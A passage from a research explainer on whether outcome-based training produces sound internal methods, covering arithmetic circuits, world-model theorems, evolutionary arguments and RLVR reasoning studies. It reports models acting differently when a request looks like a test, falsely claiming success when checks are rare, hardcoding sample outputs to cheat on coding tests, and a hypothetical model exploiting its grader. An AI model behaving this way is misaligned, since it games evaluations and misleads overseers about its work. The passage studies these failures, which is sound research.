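When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to make 15 and carrying the 1. The tracing showed no such procedure. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and that this was separate from how it learned to add. Its explanation was wrong, but this doesn't show that its answer depended on the wrong features, since both paths used the numbers in the sum.

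### What training on answers strengthened

Newer models also represent numbers internally, but the trigonometric account may explain less of what they do. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) changed parts of the internal state of a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 to see whether its answer would change to match. Changing the parts that best fitted the circles produced only 23% of the full effect, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1.

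Gemma represented sums similarly in text and in pictures. Changes that worked for text had much less effect when applied directly to pictures, but after the researchers rotated and rescaled them, changes carried between text and pictures had 91% of the effect of changes made for the target format. The model therefore seems to use a representation of the number itself, not just separate associations for text and pictures. The researchers tested only two-digit arithmetic that the model already got right, so the results don't establish how well the method works on harder problems.

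In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested what further training on correct answers changes. Llama 3.1 answered 36.3% of 1,074 questions about months correctly, mostly failing when the sum was above 12. They trained it on questions with sums up to 24, judging only the answers, and tested it on sums up to 96. Accuracy rose to 71.9%, with the largest gains on sums within the training range and sums from 25 to 36.

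The extra training sharpened the circles based on ten that the model already used for addition, but not a circle of twelve, which would suit months better. What a model has already learned can therefore affect which method further training strengthens, even when another method would fit the task more naturally. When the researchers copied the sharper circles into the original model, accuracy rose only to 37.3%, so the training must also have changed something else that contributed to the improvement.

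### Safe behaviour that depended on writing style

Training can also teach a model to rely on a cue unrelated to the task. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* (2026) describes experiments by Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues on language models trained with reinforcement learning. In one, the models received harmful and harmless requests written in different styles. They learned to behave safely when a situation resembled a test and unsafely when it resembled ordinary use, relying on superficial cues such as writing style. For instance, a safety tester might write formally, while an ordinary user might make typing mistakes.

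Style is much easier for a model to detect than harm, because the model doesn't have to work out what a request would lead to. The models might have treated a formal style as a sign that the request was harmful, or as a sign that someone was testing them, which would be a case of evaluation awareness. A formal but harmless request would help to separate these explanations, since a model should refuse it if it associates formality with harm but could help if it associates formality with testing. IBM's article gives no figures for the experiment, so it shows that models can learn to depend on style but not how often they do.

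In another experiment, the models had to report whether their own answers were correct. When checks were rare, they learned to claim success whether or not they were right, since false claims were seldom penalized. IBM Research also reports that models exploited flaws in training more often as they became more capable, even while they got better at the intended tasks.

### Can many heuristics respond to the right features?

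The partial rules in a bag of heuristics can add up to a general method. For example, neither Claude's estimate nor its rule for last digits can give the sum alone, but together they determine it if the last digit is correct and the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. For 36 + 59, 95 is the only number ending in 5 that is less than 5 away from the estimate of 92.

If 36 + 59 becomes 37 + 59, the last digit of the answer changes to 6 and the model should answer 96. If it becomes 46 + 59, the last digit stays the same but the estimate should rise by about ten, giving 105. As long as the estimate is close enough, combining it with the last digit gives an answer that changes whenever the sum changes. This is appropriateness-sensitive processing, even though it differs from the method people learn at school. When the estimate is too far off, the answer can be wrong by exactly ten.

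The rule for last digits also isn't a heuristic in the usual sense. The last digits of two numbers completely determine the last digit of their sum, so the rule doesn't rely on a correlation that could fail. Some of the other neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found may likewise carry out part of a correct calculation. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) makes the related point that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model.

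Whether the rules keep working in unfamiliar settings also matters. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude used its rule for 6 and 9 in tables of costs, astronomical measurements and academic citations. In one citation, it had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960. When the researchers replaced the rule for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as the new rule required.

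The evidence from Llama is more mixed. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested Llama 3 models on the same calculations written as symbols, word problems and computer code. A common set of neurons was important in all three formats, but the 8-billion-parameter model got 96.9% of multiplications right in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in word problems. The format doesn't affect the product of two numbers, so the model's answers depended partly on something irrelevant.

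They then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt to the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. They concluded that the model usually fails because the same neurons are in the wrong state, not because it uses different neurons. But the copied activity may already have contained the answer, so this result doesn't prove that both attempts used the same method.

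Arithmetic is also an unusually easy case, because a few properties determine the answer. Nobody has a similar list of properties for deception. A chatbot that blocks requests containing "trick", "fool" or "fake" could still help someone make an aunt think that a property deed is a birthday card. Blocking "think" as well would stop that request, but it would also stop an innocent request to help an aunt think about retirement.

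Rules about what the aunt will believe, whether it is true and what she stands to lose would work better, because those features make the request deceptive. Enough of these rules could respond to deception together even if none could recognise it alone. But adding more rules wouldn't help if they all relied on the same irrelevant cue, such as formal writing, because they would all fail on the same badly typed request.

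## When demanding tasks require the right internal structure

The more situations a set of simple rules has to cover, the more rules it needs and the more chances it has to fail. If tasks were varied and difficult enough, perhaps no set of simple rules could succeed at them, and any system that did succeed would have to depend on the features that make its answers right. Selecting systems by their outcomes would then be enough to produce systems that are right for the right reasons. One objection is that a system could get everything right without understanding, by looking up the answers.

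### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up stored replies. He was discussing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Only a finite number of conversations can take place in an hour-long test, so Block imagined programmers writing out and storing every one in which the machine's side is sensible. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with everything typed so far and gives the next line. Block thought such a machine would have no more intelligence than a toaster.

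Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how a system produces it, not only on what the system does or would do. But he didn't require the processing to be human. He thought it would be chauvinism to call Martians who wrote good scientific papers unintelligent because their minds worked differently from ours. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence, but argues that the reason is the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

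Another reply is that nobody could build the memorising machine. Suppose the judge can choose among 1,000 remarks at each of 30 turns. The machine then needs replies for $1{,}000^{30} = 10^{90}$ conversations, while the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber's *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015) defends the Turing test and concludes that no such machine could pass it.

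Block accepted that his machine was impractical and said his argument required only that it be possible in principle. But AI training produces physical systems, so the size of the lookup table matters. A system that handles conversations nobody anticipated must be exploiting some regularity in them. If the test is easy, that regularity can still be a superficial cue. Block mentions a 1960s program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. It fooled people in short conversations by looking for keywords such as "father" and asking a stock question about them.

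### Harder tasks leave fewer solutions

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins gave the general idea a name in 2024, the contravariance principle. For a network of a given size, the harder the task, the fewer mechanisms can do it, and so the more alike any two successful networks are likely to be. The sets of mechanisms from the earlier discussion of underdetermination show why. If $P_A$ contains the mechanisms that succeed at task $A$, and $P_B$ those that succeed at task $B$, then the mechanisms that succeed at both are

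$$P_{A \text{ and } B} = P_A \cap P_B.$$

Adding a task can remove mechanisms from the set but can never add any.

Cao and Yamins wanted to explain why artificial networks often resemble brains. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) review the evidence in *Contravariance Theory*. The better a network is at tasks such as recognising objects, the more closely its internal activity tends to match recordings from the brain. Networks trained only to label photographs also develop units that respond to edges at particular angles, as many neurons do in the first visual area of the cortex.

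Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version of the principle. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a linear formula, plus a constant, converts one network's activity there into the other's. Strong alignment requires individual units to match one another, apart from a change of scale. If two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, then under certain conditions

$$\text{fraction of units that match} \ge \frac{m}{d},$$

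where $d$ is the number of units in the first network's earlier layer and $m$ is the smallest number that any network of that design must use there to do the task. The proof relies on the way units transform their inputs. A common type of unit outputs zero until its input becomes positive, which puts a kink in the signal it sends on. A linear conversion can't remove the kink, so the other network must have one in the same place. A further theorem shows that, for small enough networks on hard enough tasks, weak alignment at the last layer spreads back through all the earlier ones.

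Both theorems assume the networks are already alike in some respect. They also guarantee much less for large networks. If a task needs 90 units and the layer has 100, at least 90% of the units must match, but if the layer has 10,000, the guarantee falls to 0.9%. Large language models have a lot of spare capacity, which they can use to store exceptions to a heuristic.

Networks can also converge on the wrong mechanism. The smallest network that handles the four training requests about tricks would probably use a rule that detects the word "trick", and so would every other network that small. Longer and more complicated letters would make the task harder, but networks could still use that rule. A harder task helps only if it includes cases where the rule fails.

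### Agents that adapt to changed conditions

Some theorems identify what a successful system must have learned. An early attempt was the good regulator theorem of 1970, in which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that any good controller of a system must be a model of that system. But their proof allows the "model" to be a controller that does the same thing whatever happens.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a more informative result about agents that keep making good decisions when their environment changes. The paper represents the environment as a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. The agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility, which measures how good the outcome is. The agent's regret, $\delta$, is the expected utility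 it loses compared with the best possible decision.

An experimenter may change the environment by forcing a variable to take some value, by altering its value according to a fixed rule, or by choosing randomly among such changes. Suppose the agent's regret stays at or below $\delta$ after every change of this kind. The experimenter can then use its decisions alone to reconstruct an approximate map of everything that directly or indirectly causes the utility. The error in each probability is at most

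$$|P'(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i) - P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)| \le \gamma(\delta), \qquad \gamma(0) = 0,$$

where $P$ is the true probability that a variable has the value $v_i$ given the values $\mathrm{pa}_i$ of its direct causes, and $P'$ is the reconstructed one. When $\delta$ is small, $\gamma$ grows in proportion to it. The map is exact if the agent has no regret, but otherwise it may leave out weak causal links.

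The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. For example, a doctor must decide whether to treat patients without examining them. Treating an ill patient scores 1, treating a healthy one scores −1, and doing nothing scores 0, so the best doctor treats whenever the chance of illness is above 50%. A chemical makes 80% of exposed people ill, and the experimenter tells the doctor that a fraction $q$ of the patients were exposed and that the rest are certainly healthy. The chance of illness is then $0.8q$, so the best doctor starts treating when $q$ passes 0.625. From that switching point, the experimenter can calculate the rate of illness among exposed people, $0.5/0.625 = 0.8$. Similar questions give the rate for people kept away from the chemical, and the difference between the two rates shows that the chemical causes illness. If the doctor has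 a regret of up to 0.05, the switch could come anywhere from about 0.59 to 0.66, so the estimate would fall between 76% and 84%.

The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition behind the general case. To keep utility high despite disturbances, an agent must know how the direct causes of utility affect it, what affects those causes and how, and so on up the causal chain.

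To simplify the problem, the theorem assumes that the agent knows which change has taken place and that its decision doesn't influence the variables that the utility depends on. It also excludes some finely balanced environments. The most demanding assumption is that the agent copes with changes to every relevant variable, including hidden ones. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have learned less complete causal maps.

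This is a good argument that heuristics can't support success under all conditions. But the theorem begins with an agent that already succeeds under all the changes. It doesn't show that training on a limited set of cases will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal map that its training data leave undetermined.

### Agents that achieve long goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. Taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with some probability. They define a world model as an approximation of all these probabilities. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that it sees which state it is in, and that it doesn't choose its actions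 at random.

A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. An agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal, its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. From the choices of any such agent, an experimenter can estimate each probability $p$, and the estimate satisfies

$$\text{error} \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{1-\delta} \cdot \frac{p\,(1-p)}{n-1}}.$$

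With a failure rate of 10%, the largest possible errors are:

| Longest goal ($n$) | Error if the true probability is 50% | Error if the true probability is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 23.6 points | 4.7 points |
| 101 | 7.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 1,001 | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| 10,001 | 0.7 points | 0.1 points |

An agent that often fails may still need an accurate model if its goals are long enough. With a failure rate of 90% on goals of 1,001 steps, it would have to encode a 50% probability to within about 7 percentage points. An agent's model could leave out rare events, however. At 101 steps, the possible error for an event with a 1% chance is larger than the chance itself, so an agent could meet the standard while treating the event as impossible. That omission could matter a great deal if the event is a disaster.

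The proof again relies on finding where the robot's choice switches. Suppose a door opens on 70% of a robot's pushes. The experimenter has the robot choose between two goals, having the door open at most $r$ times in ten pushes or having it open more than $r$ times. The robot signals its choice with its first action. When $r$ is 6, the door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times, so the best robot chooses that goal. When $r$ is 7, the door has a 62% chance of opening at most seven times, so the robot switches. The switch at seven out of ten reveals roughly how often the door opens. More pushes give a finer estimate, and the experimenter can repeat the procedure for every state and action.

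None of this applies to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. To open one of two doors with a single push, a robot needs to know which is more likely to open, but not how likely either is. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect success at such goals puts no useful limit on the individual probabilities.

They also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's main assumption. Even so, the average error in the recovered model fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals, at about the rate the theorem would predict.

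### What the tasks have to test

*World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that no agent can be equally reliable at all possible goals in a complex environment, and proposes tests to find the parts of the world that an agent has modelled well. The theorem's proof uses only a small set of goals, so this result weakens the theorem less than it may seem. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves a partial version of the theorem, in which an agent that is competent with a limited range of actions has a model of what those actions do.

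Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires an agent only to do well on average. The agent may choose at random and see only part of its environment. Under these conditions, it needs a memory. Suppose it must bet on whether a key is in a closed drawer. If it saw someone put the key there, there is a 75% chance the key is still inside. If it saw someone take the key away, the chance is 25%. The drawer looks the same in both cases, so an agent that didn't remember what it saw would make the same bet in both, and in one of them would win 25% of the time instead of 75%.

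But a system only needs to make the distinctions that affect its success. An agent betting at even odds doesn't need to tell a 60% chance from a 90% chance, since the best bet is the same. Nayebi proves that even perfect betting at these odds can leave the probabilities unknown, and that bets at many different odds would reveal them.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that choose at random, if their failure rate is below 50%, and to agents that can't see the true state of the world. But the extension still defines goals by the true state, a related limitation that matters more for AI training. Cifuentes notes that an agent whose goals concern only what it observes may succeed perfectly without knowing the world behind the observations. For example, rewarding a vault's guard system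 only for what the camera shows would give it no incentive to distinguish a diamond from a perfect fake.

Varied goals also can't substitute for varied conditions. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent could be perfect at every goal in its environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. It would need to know this to cope with changes to the environment.

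Even with the right tasks, the theorems don't exclude Block's machine. An experimenter could also recover the transition probabilities by asking the same questions of a table that listed the best action for every goal and history. The argument from size helps, because the number of possible goals grows so quickly with their length that no physical table could cover them all. But Richens and colleagues accept that they have shown only that the agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

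### Does survival favour true beliefs?

Natural selection has run the longest trial of outcome-based selection, and surviving is a demanding task. Alvin Plantinga nevertheless argues that it gives us little reason to expect true beliefs. His target, in *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), and later work, is the combination of evolution with naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God. The argument has four steps:

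1. Natural selection favours behaviour that helps animals survive and reproduce, and beliefs matter to it only through behaviour.
2. Many false beliefs would produce the same behaviour as true ones. So if naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that human minds are reliable is either low or impossible to estimate.
3. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to doubt all of their beliefs.
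4. Those beliefs include naturalism and evolution, so it is irrational to believe both.

Plantinga imagines Paul, a prehistoric man who needs to run away from a tiger. Paul might run because he believes the tiger will eat him, or because he wants to pet it and believes that running away is the best way to do so. He survives either way. Plantinga calculates that if each of 1,000 independent beliefs had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that at least three-quarters were true would be less than $10^{-58}$.

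Beliefs aren't independent, though, and people use the same ones for many purposes. Paul's false belief saves him once, but he also has to warn his children, set traps, and approach the animals he can pet. If he thinks running away is how to pet things, he will run from his dog too. He would need a new error to cancel the old one in each situation, which is much more complicated than being right about tigers. Like the agents in the theorems, he has to use what he knows for many goals.

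In a better example from Plantinga, Paul thinks that everything is conscious, so all his beliefs are about "that conscious tree" or "that conscious rock". If trees and rocks aren't conscious, many of his beliefs are false, yet he still picks the right fruit. But Paul is still right about which trees bear fruit and which animals are dangerous, so the example shows only that natural selection can't remove errors that never affect behavior. Nayebi's work has a similar limit. Under further assumptions, two agents that do well on the same tests and make no unnecessary distinctions must make the same distinctions, but they may label them differently.

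### Tracking in a hostile world

Kim Sterelny's *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) explains in more detail when selection favours something better than reliance on a simple cue. A cockroach runs when it feels a puff of air, which often means that a toad is striking. Sterelny calls a mechanism that links one cue to one response a detection system. It works well when the cue is reliable and false alarms do little harm. Other animals have robust tracking, meaning they use several cues to track the same thing. A bird might recognise a hawk by its outline, its flight or the alarm calls of other birds, and still recognise it when one of these is missing.

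Robust tracking requires more brain tissue and often more time, so selection favours it only when the benefit outweighs these demands. Suppose a cue misleads an animal in 1% of encounters, each mistake loses it 10 units of food, and robust tracking uses the equivalent of 0.5 units per encounter. Relying on the cue loses 0.1 units per encounter on average, so selection favours the cue. If the cue misled the animal in 10% of encounters, relying on it would lose 1 unit on average, and selection would favour robust tracking even if it left a few mistakes.

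According to Sterelny, other organisms are a major reason cues become unreliable. Predators hide, prey disguise themselves and rivals bluff. Some female fireflies copy the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that respond. The physical environment can be confusing, but it doesn't adapt to exploit an animal's weaknesses.

Sterelny also describes decoupled representations, which track something without being tied to any one response. An animal that knows where a river is can use that knowledge to drink, to escape or to find its way home. Having many uses for the same information favours a general model, as in the theorem about long and varied goals.

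AI developers can make training hostile in Sterelny's sense by having people or other models search for requests on which a chatbot's cues fail. Without such a search, the chatbot's situation is closer to the cockroach's. Its cues may be right 99% of the time, and the training data doesn't shift toward the 1% of cases where they are wrong.

### Evolution and moral beliefs

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street argues that evolution has strongly influenced what people value. She argues that moral realists, who think some things are right or good independently of anyone's attitudes, can't explain how this influence relates to the independent truths. Her argument uses a difference between moral truths and physical dangers such as tigers. Tigers affect survival whether or not anyone has beliefs about them, but it is less clear that moral truths do.

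If there is no relation, evolution has pushed people's values in directions that have nothing to do with the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which could get there only by a remarkable coincidence.

If realists say there is a relation, they presumably mean that recognising moral truths helped our ancestors to reproduce. Street thinks there is a simpler explanation. Ancestors who believed they should care for their children did so, and therefore left more descendants. This explanation works equally well whether the belief was true or false. By contrast, we can't explain why believing that a tiger was nearby helped Paul's ancestors without mentioning the tiger.

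Realists can reply that people have corrected many of their inherited values by reflecting on them. Street answers that people judge each value by their other values, which evolution has also influenced. David Enoch replies instead that if survival is at least somewhat good, and evolution made people value what helps them survive, their values will tend to be right even though evolution didn't select values for being true. That would explain why people's values match moral truth, but it assumes that survival is good, which is one of the beliefs in question. Street concludes that moral truths depend on people's attitudes.

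Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, apply arguments like Street's to the choice of values for AI systems. They compare these arguments to learning that someone has given you a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. If evolution has undermined human values in this way, developers who match an AI system to human preferences may be giving it mistaken values.

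Developers might try to avoid this by telling the system to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is. Dale and Saad reply that choosing this standard is itself a value judgement, so a sufficiently general argument would undermine it too. They don't claim that such general arguments succeed, and they find narrower ones more plausible, such as those against belief in retribution. But even an unsound argument could cause harm if it convinced a capable AI system to abandon good values. They favour a parliamentary approach, which would give several moral views some influence.

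Dale and Saad discuss which values an AI system's behaviour should match, and set aside which it should represent internally. But Street's reasoning also applies to what a system learns. If a chatbot states that deception is wrong because raters approved of such statements, that explanation doesn't require deception to be wrong. The chatbot has one advantage over our ancestors, because raters, unlike natural selection, can think about moral reasons before approving a statement. Its moral statements can be sensitive to those reasons, but only as sensitive as the raters are, unless it has learned something better from other material.

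### From knowing to caring

A chatbot that reliably recognises deceptive requests needs the same understanding of other people's beliefs that a successful fraudster needs. Demanding tasks may therefore require a system to understand deception without making it honest.

The theorems can't be used to tell the chatbot from the fraudster, because they take the agent's goal as given. Richens and colleagues compare their result with planning, which uses a goal and a world model to decide how to behave, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which uses an agent's behaviour and a world model to infer its goal. Their theorem uses behaviour and a goal to recover the world model. Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any utility that depends on the variables the model covers, so the same knowledge would serve almost any motive.

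That knowledge can include how the grader decides. During training, the utility is in effect the score, and the grader's judgement is one of its direct causes, all of which Richens and Everitt's theorem covers. If developers varied the grading as well as the tasks, using strict raters for some requests and lenient ones for others, a system that scored well under every such change would have to learn how the raters decide. Nayebi similarly proves that when the best response to the same situation depends on a hidden condition, which he calls a regime, an agent that does well must keep track of the regime.

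A system with a good model of its grader could still care about the task, just as a student can know what an examiner likes and still care about the subject. It could also be a fitness-seeker, as described in the behavioral selection model. In that case, a more accurate model of the grader could let it gain more from the grader's mistakes.

Knowledge can also make the intended motive easier to learn. If a chatbot already represents what an aunt will believe about a property deed, it may need only a small adjustment to start refusing on that basis. A similarly small adjustment may instead lead it to act on what a rater will think of its reply, if it already represents that too. Harder tasks tend to improve both representations, so they don't determine which one training will connect to the chatbot's behaviour.

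## What rewarding correct answers does to reasoning

RLVR rewards only final answers, but it also changes the reasoning in a model's chain of thought. Whether that reasoning becomes sounder depends on how often sound and faulty reasoning each lead to the correct answer.

### How a reward changes the model

DeepSeek trained R1 with a form of RLVR that compares a model's attempts at a problem with one another. Each round works as follows:

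1. The model makes $G$ attempts at the same problem.
2. A program gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The training program calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group's rewards, and converts each reward into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. A larger advantage has a stronger effect.

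If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six are correct, the figures are +0.58 and −1.73. A correct answer therefore counts for more when the model rarely finds it. If all eight are correct, no attempt did better than the others, so the model learns nothing from that problem, even if some of the attempts contain poor reasoning.

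### Why sound reasoning should become more common

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this procedure favours sound reasoning even though nothing checks the reasoning. They count a chain of thought as sound if it is logically accurate and complete. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the attempts at a problem are sound, sound attempts give the correct answer with probability $\alpha$, and faulty ones do so with probability $\beta$. In a large group, the average advantages are close to

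$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{faulty: } \frac{-p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$ and $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$.

If $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, sound attempts have a positive average advantage and faulty attempts a negative one, so training on the problem should make sound reasoning more common. Wen and colleagues think $\alpha$ is usually greater, because a model trained on a huge amount of text is good at predicting which conclusions follow from which steps.

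For example, suppose 30 of 100 attempts are sound, and sound attempts succeed 90% of the time and faulty ones 20%. A sound attempt might fail because the model miscopies its result or because the program doesn't recognise an unusual way of writing it. The mean reward is 0.41 and the standard deviation is 0.49.

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 sound attempts | 27 | 3 | +1.00 |
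| 70 faulty attempts | 14 | 56 | −0.43 |
| Advantage of each attempt | +1.20 | −0.83 | |

On average, training favours sound reasoning by a wide margin. But 14 of the 41 rewarded answers (34%) are false positives, and each has the same advantage, +1.20, as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning. Faulty reasoning becomes less common only because it also produced 56 wrong answers.

Faulty reasoning can also include a method that works much better than the average for faulty reasoning. Suppose 10 of the 70 faulty attempts use a shortcut that succeeds 95% of the time, and the other 60 succeed 7.5% of the time. Faulty reasoning still succeeds 20% of the time overall, so the assumption holds. But the shortcut's average advantage is +1.10, which is higher than that of sound reasoning. Training would at first make both the shortcut and sound reasoning more common, and the other faulty methods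 less common. Once those other methods had disappeared, every faulty attempt would use the shortcut, and faulty reasoning would succeed more often than sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues expect $\beta$ to fall during training, but selection can also raise it by keeping the faulty methods that work.

### When faulty reasoning succeeds more often

If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, training favours faulty reasoning. Suppose sound solutions succeed only 60% of the time because they are long and the model often runs out of space before stating its answer, while guessing from a pattern succeeds 70% of the time. If 30% of attempts are sound and the rest are guesses, the average advantages are −0.15 for sound reasoning and +0.06 for guessing. Wen and colleagues accept that RLVR can strengthen a mistaken habit that a model may have picked up, if the habit happens to give correct answers.

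The form of the question partly determines how often faulty reasoning succeeds. A model that reasons badly and then guesses at random is right 25% of the time with four options and 10% of the time with ten. If 30% of attempts are sound and succeed 90% of the time, and the rest end in random guesses, then faulty reasoning produces 39% of the rewarded answers with four options and 21% with ten. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) argues that the wrong options should also be plausible. A model can often eliminate weak options by flawed reasoning, which leaves it with a good chance of choosing the correct one.

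Programming problems can be much stricter, because a program has to give the correct output for many inputs. *X-Coder* (2026) describes a manual check of 700 programs that a model wrote after reinforcement learning. Sixty of them contained a cheat, usually code that returned memorised outputs for the sample inputs in the problem. Of those 60, 59 failed all the hidden tests. The other also contained a correct general method, and it was the only program with a cheat among the 566 that passed. These figures don't rule out subtler faults in the programs that passed.

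The trained model still tried to cheat in 8.6% of its attempts, although cheating hardly ever worked. It may have kept trying because its reward in training was the fraction of tests passed, so a program that handled only a few memorised inputs might have earned partial credit.

### Counting only answers with sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues developed their argument to explain a puzzling result about Pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts at a problem is correct. RLVR raises Pass@1, but when $K$ is large the original model often catches up with the trained one and sometimes overtakes it. Yang Yue and colleagues concluded in 2025 that RLVR only makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find, and that it narrows the range of problems the model can solve.

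However, Pass@K gives credit for lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct one about 64% of the time.

Wen and colleagues therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct. If $D$ of $G$ attempts meet this standard, then

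$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K} \Big/ \binom{G}{K}.$$

Pass@K has the same formula, with the number of correct answers in place of $D$. In the example with 100 attempts, Pass@1 is 41% and CoT-Pass@1 is 27%.

They compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B with a version that other researchers had trained using RLVR, and used a smaller model to judge every chain of thought three times. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the original model caught up on Pass@K, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for every $K$ up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are the better evidence, because they appeared after the original model's training data ended. One 2024 problem involves rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The original model's reasoning relied on the false claim that a rhombus must be a square, but its answer, 480, was correct.

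The benefit was less clear on two sets of easier problems and absent on a set with many physics questions. The results also depend on the judge. Wen and colleagues checked some of its hardest decisions by hand, and the trained model did well even when all three judgements had to agree. But a judge that mistook well-organised text for sound reasoning could have produced a similar gap.

They also ran the training themselves and found that the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the start. After 180 steps, the model answered almost all the easier training problems correctly, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning. This is expected when training compares attempts within a group, because once every attempt at a problem is correct, those with sound reasoning no longer earn more reward than the others.

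Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, studied a much smaller model, the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2, by comparing 13 versions saved during RLVR. The model's first-try accuracy on school arithmetic problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its Pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. To see whether the model had become better at recognising errors, they planted mistakes in its correct solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from its internal states. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84 for all 13 versions, with no upward trend.

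This result is compatible with Wen and colleagues' argument, which requires the model to use sound reasoning more often but not to get better at spotting mistakes. The result is also only weak evidence that RLVR leaves such abilities unchanged, because accuracy rose by only three points and the first saved version came after 200 steps of training, so any earlier change would have gone unnoticed.

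### How many correct answers are false positives?

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, had people read the solutions instead of relying on a model. They collected 204 competition problems in a dataset called MathOlympiadEval and gave them to DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with rewards for correct answers. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience then checked the reasoning in three rounds, with a different person each time. A solution passed only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps. Common faults included guessing from a few examples and assuming the conclusion. For the 146 problems with a definite answer, the results were:

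| Source of problems | Problems | Correct answers | Correct answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a collection of school olympiad problems | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| Total | 146 | 117 | 58 |

The models got 80.1% of the answers right but reasoned soundly on only 39.7% of the problems, so about half of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning. All 58 sound solutions gave the correct answer, as did 59 of the 88 faulty ones (67%). Wen and colleagues' assumption therefore holds across the dataset, but faulty reasoning reaches the correct answer so often that the reward doesn't clearly separate it from sound reasoning. If 100 attempts at one problem had these proportions, the average advantage would be about +0.50 for sound solutions and −0.33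 for faulty ones.

The results for the International Mathematical Olympiad are more worrying. If none of a model's attempts at a problem are sound, every attempt that training strengthens is a false positive. Wen and colleagues' argument doesn't apply in that case, because training has no sound reasoning to make more common.

Guo and colleagues see their results as evidence that rewarding answers encourages shortcuts. But they didn't test the models before RLVR, and the original models may have reasoned even worse. The data would fit either a rise in a model's share of sound solutions from 20% to 40% during training or a fall from 60% to 40%.

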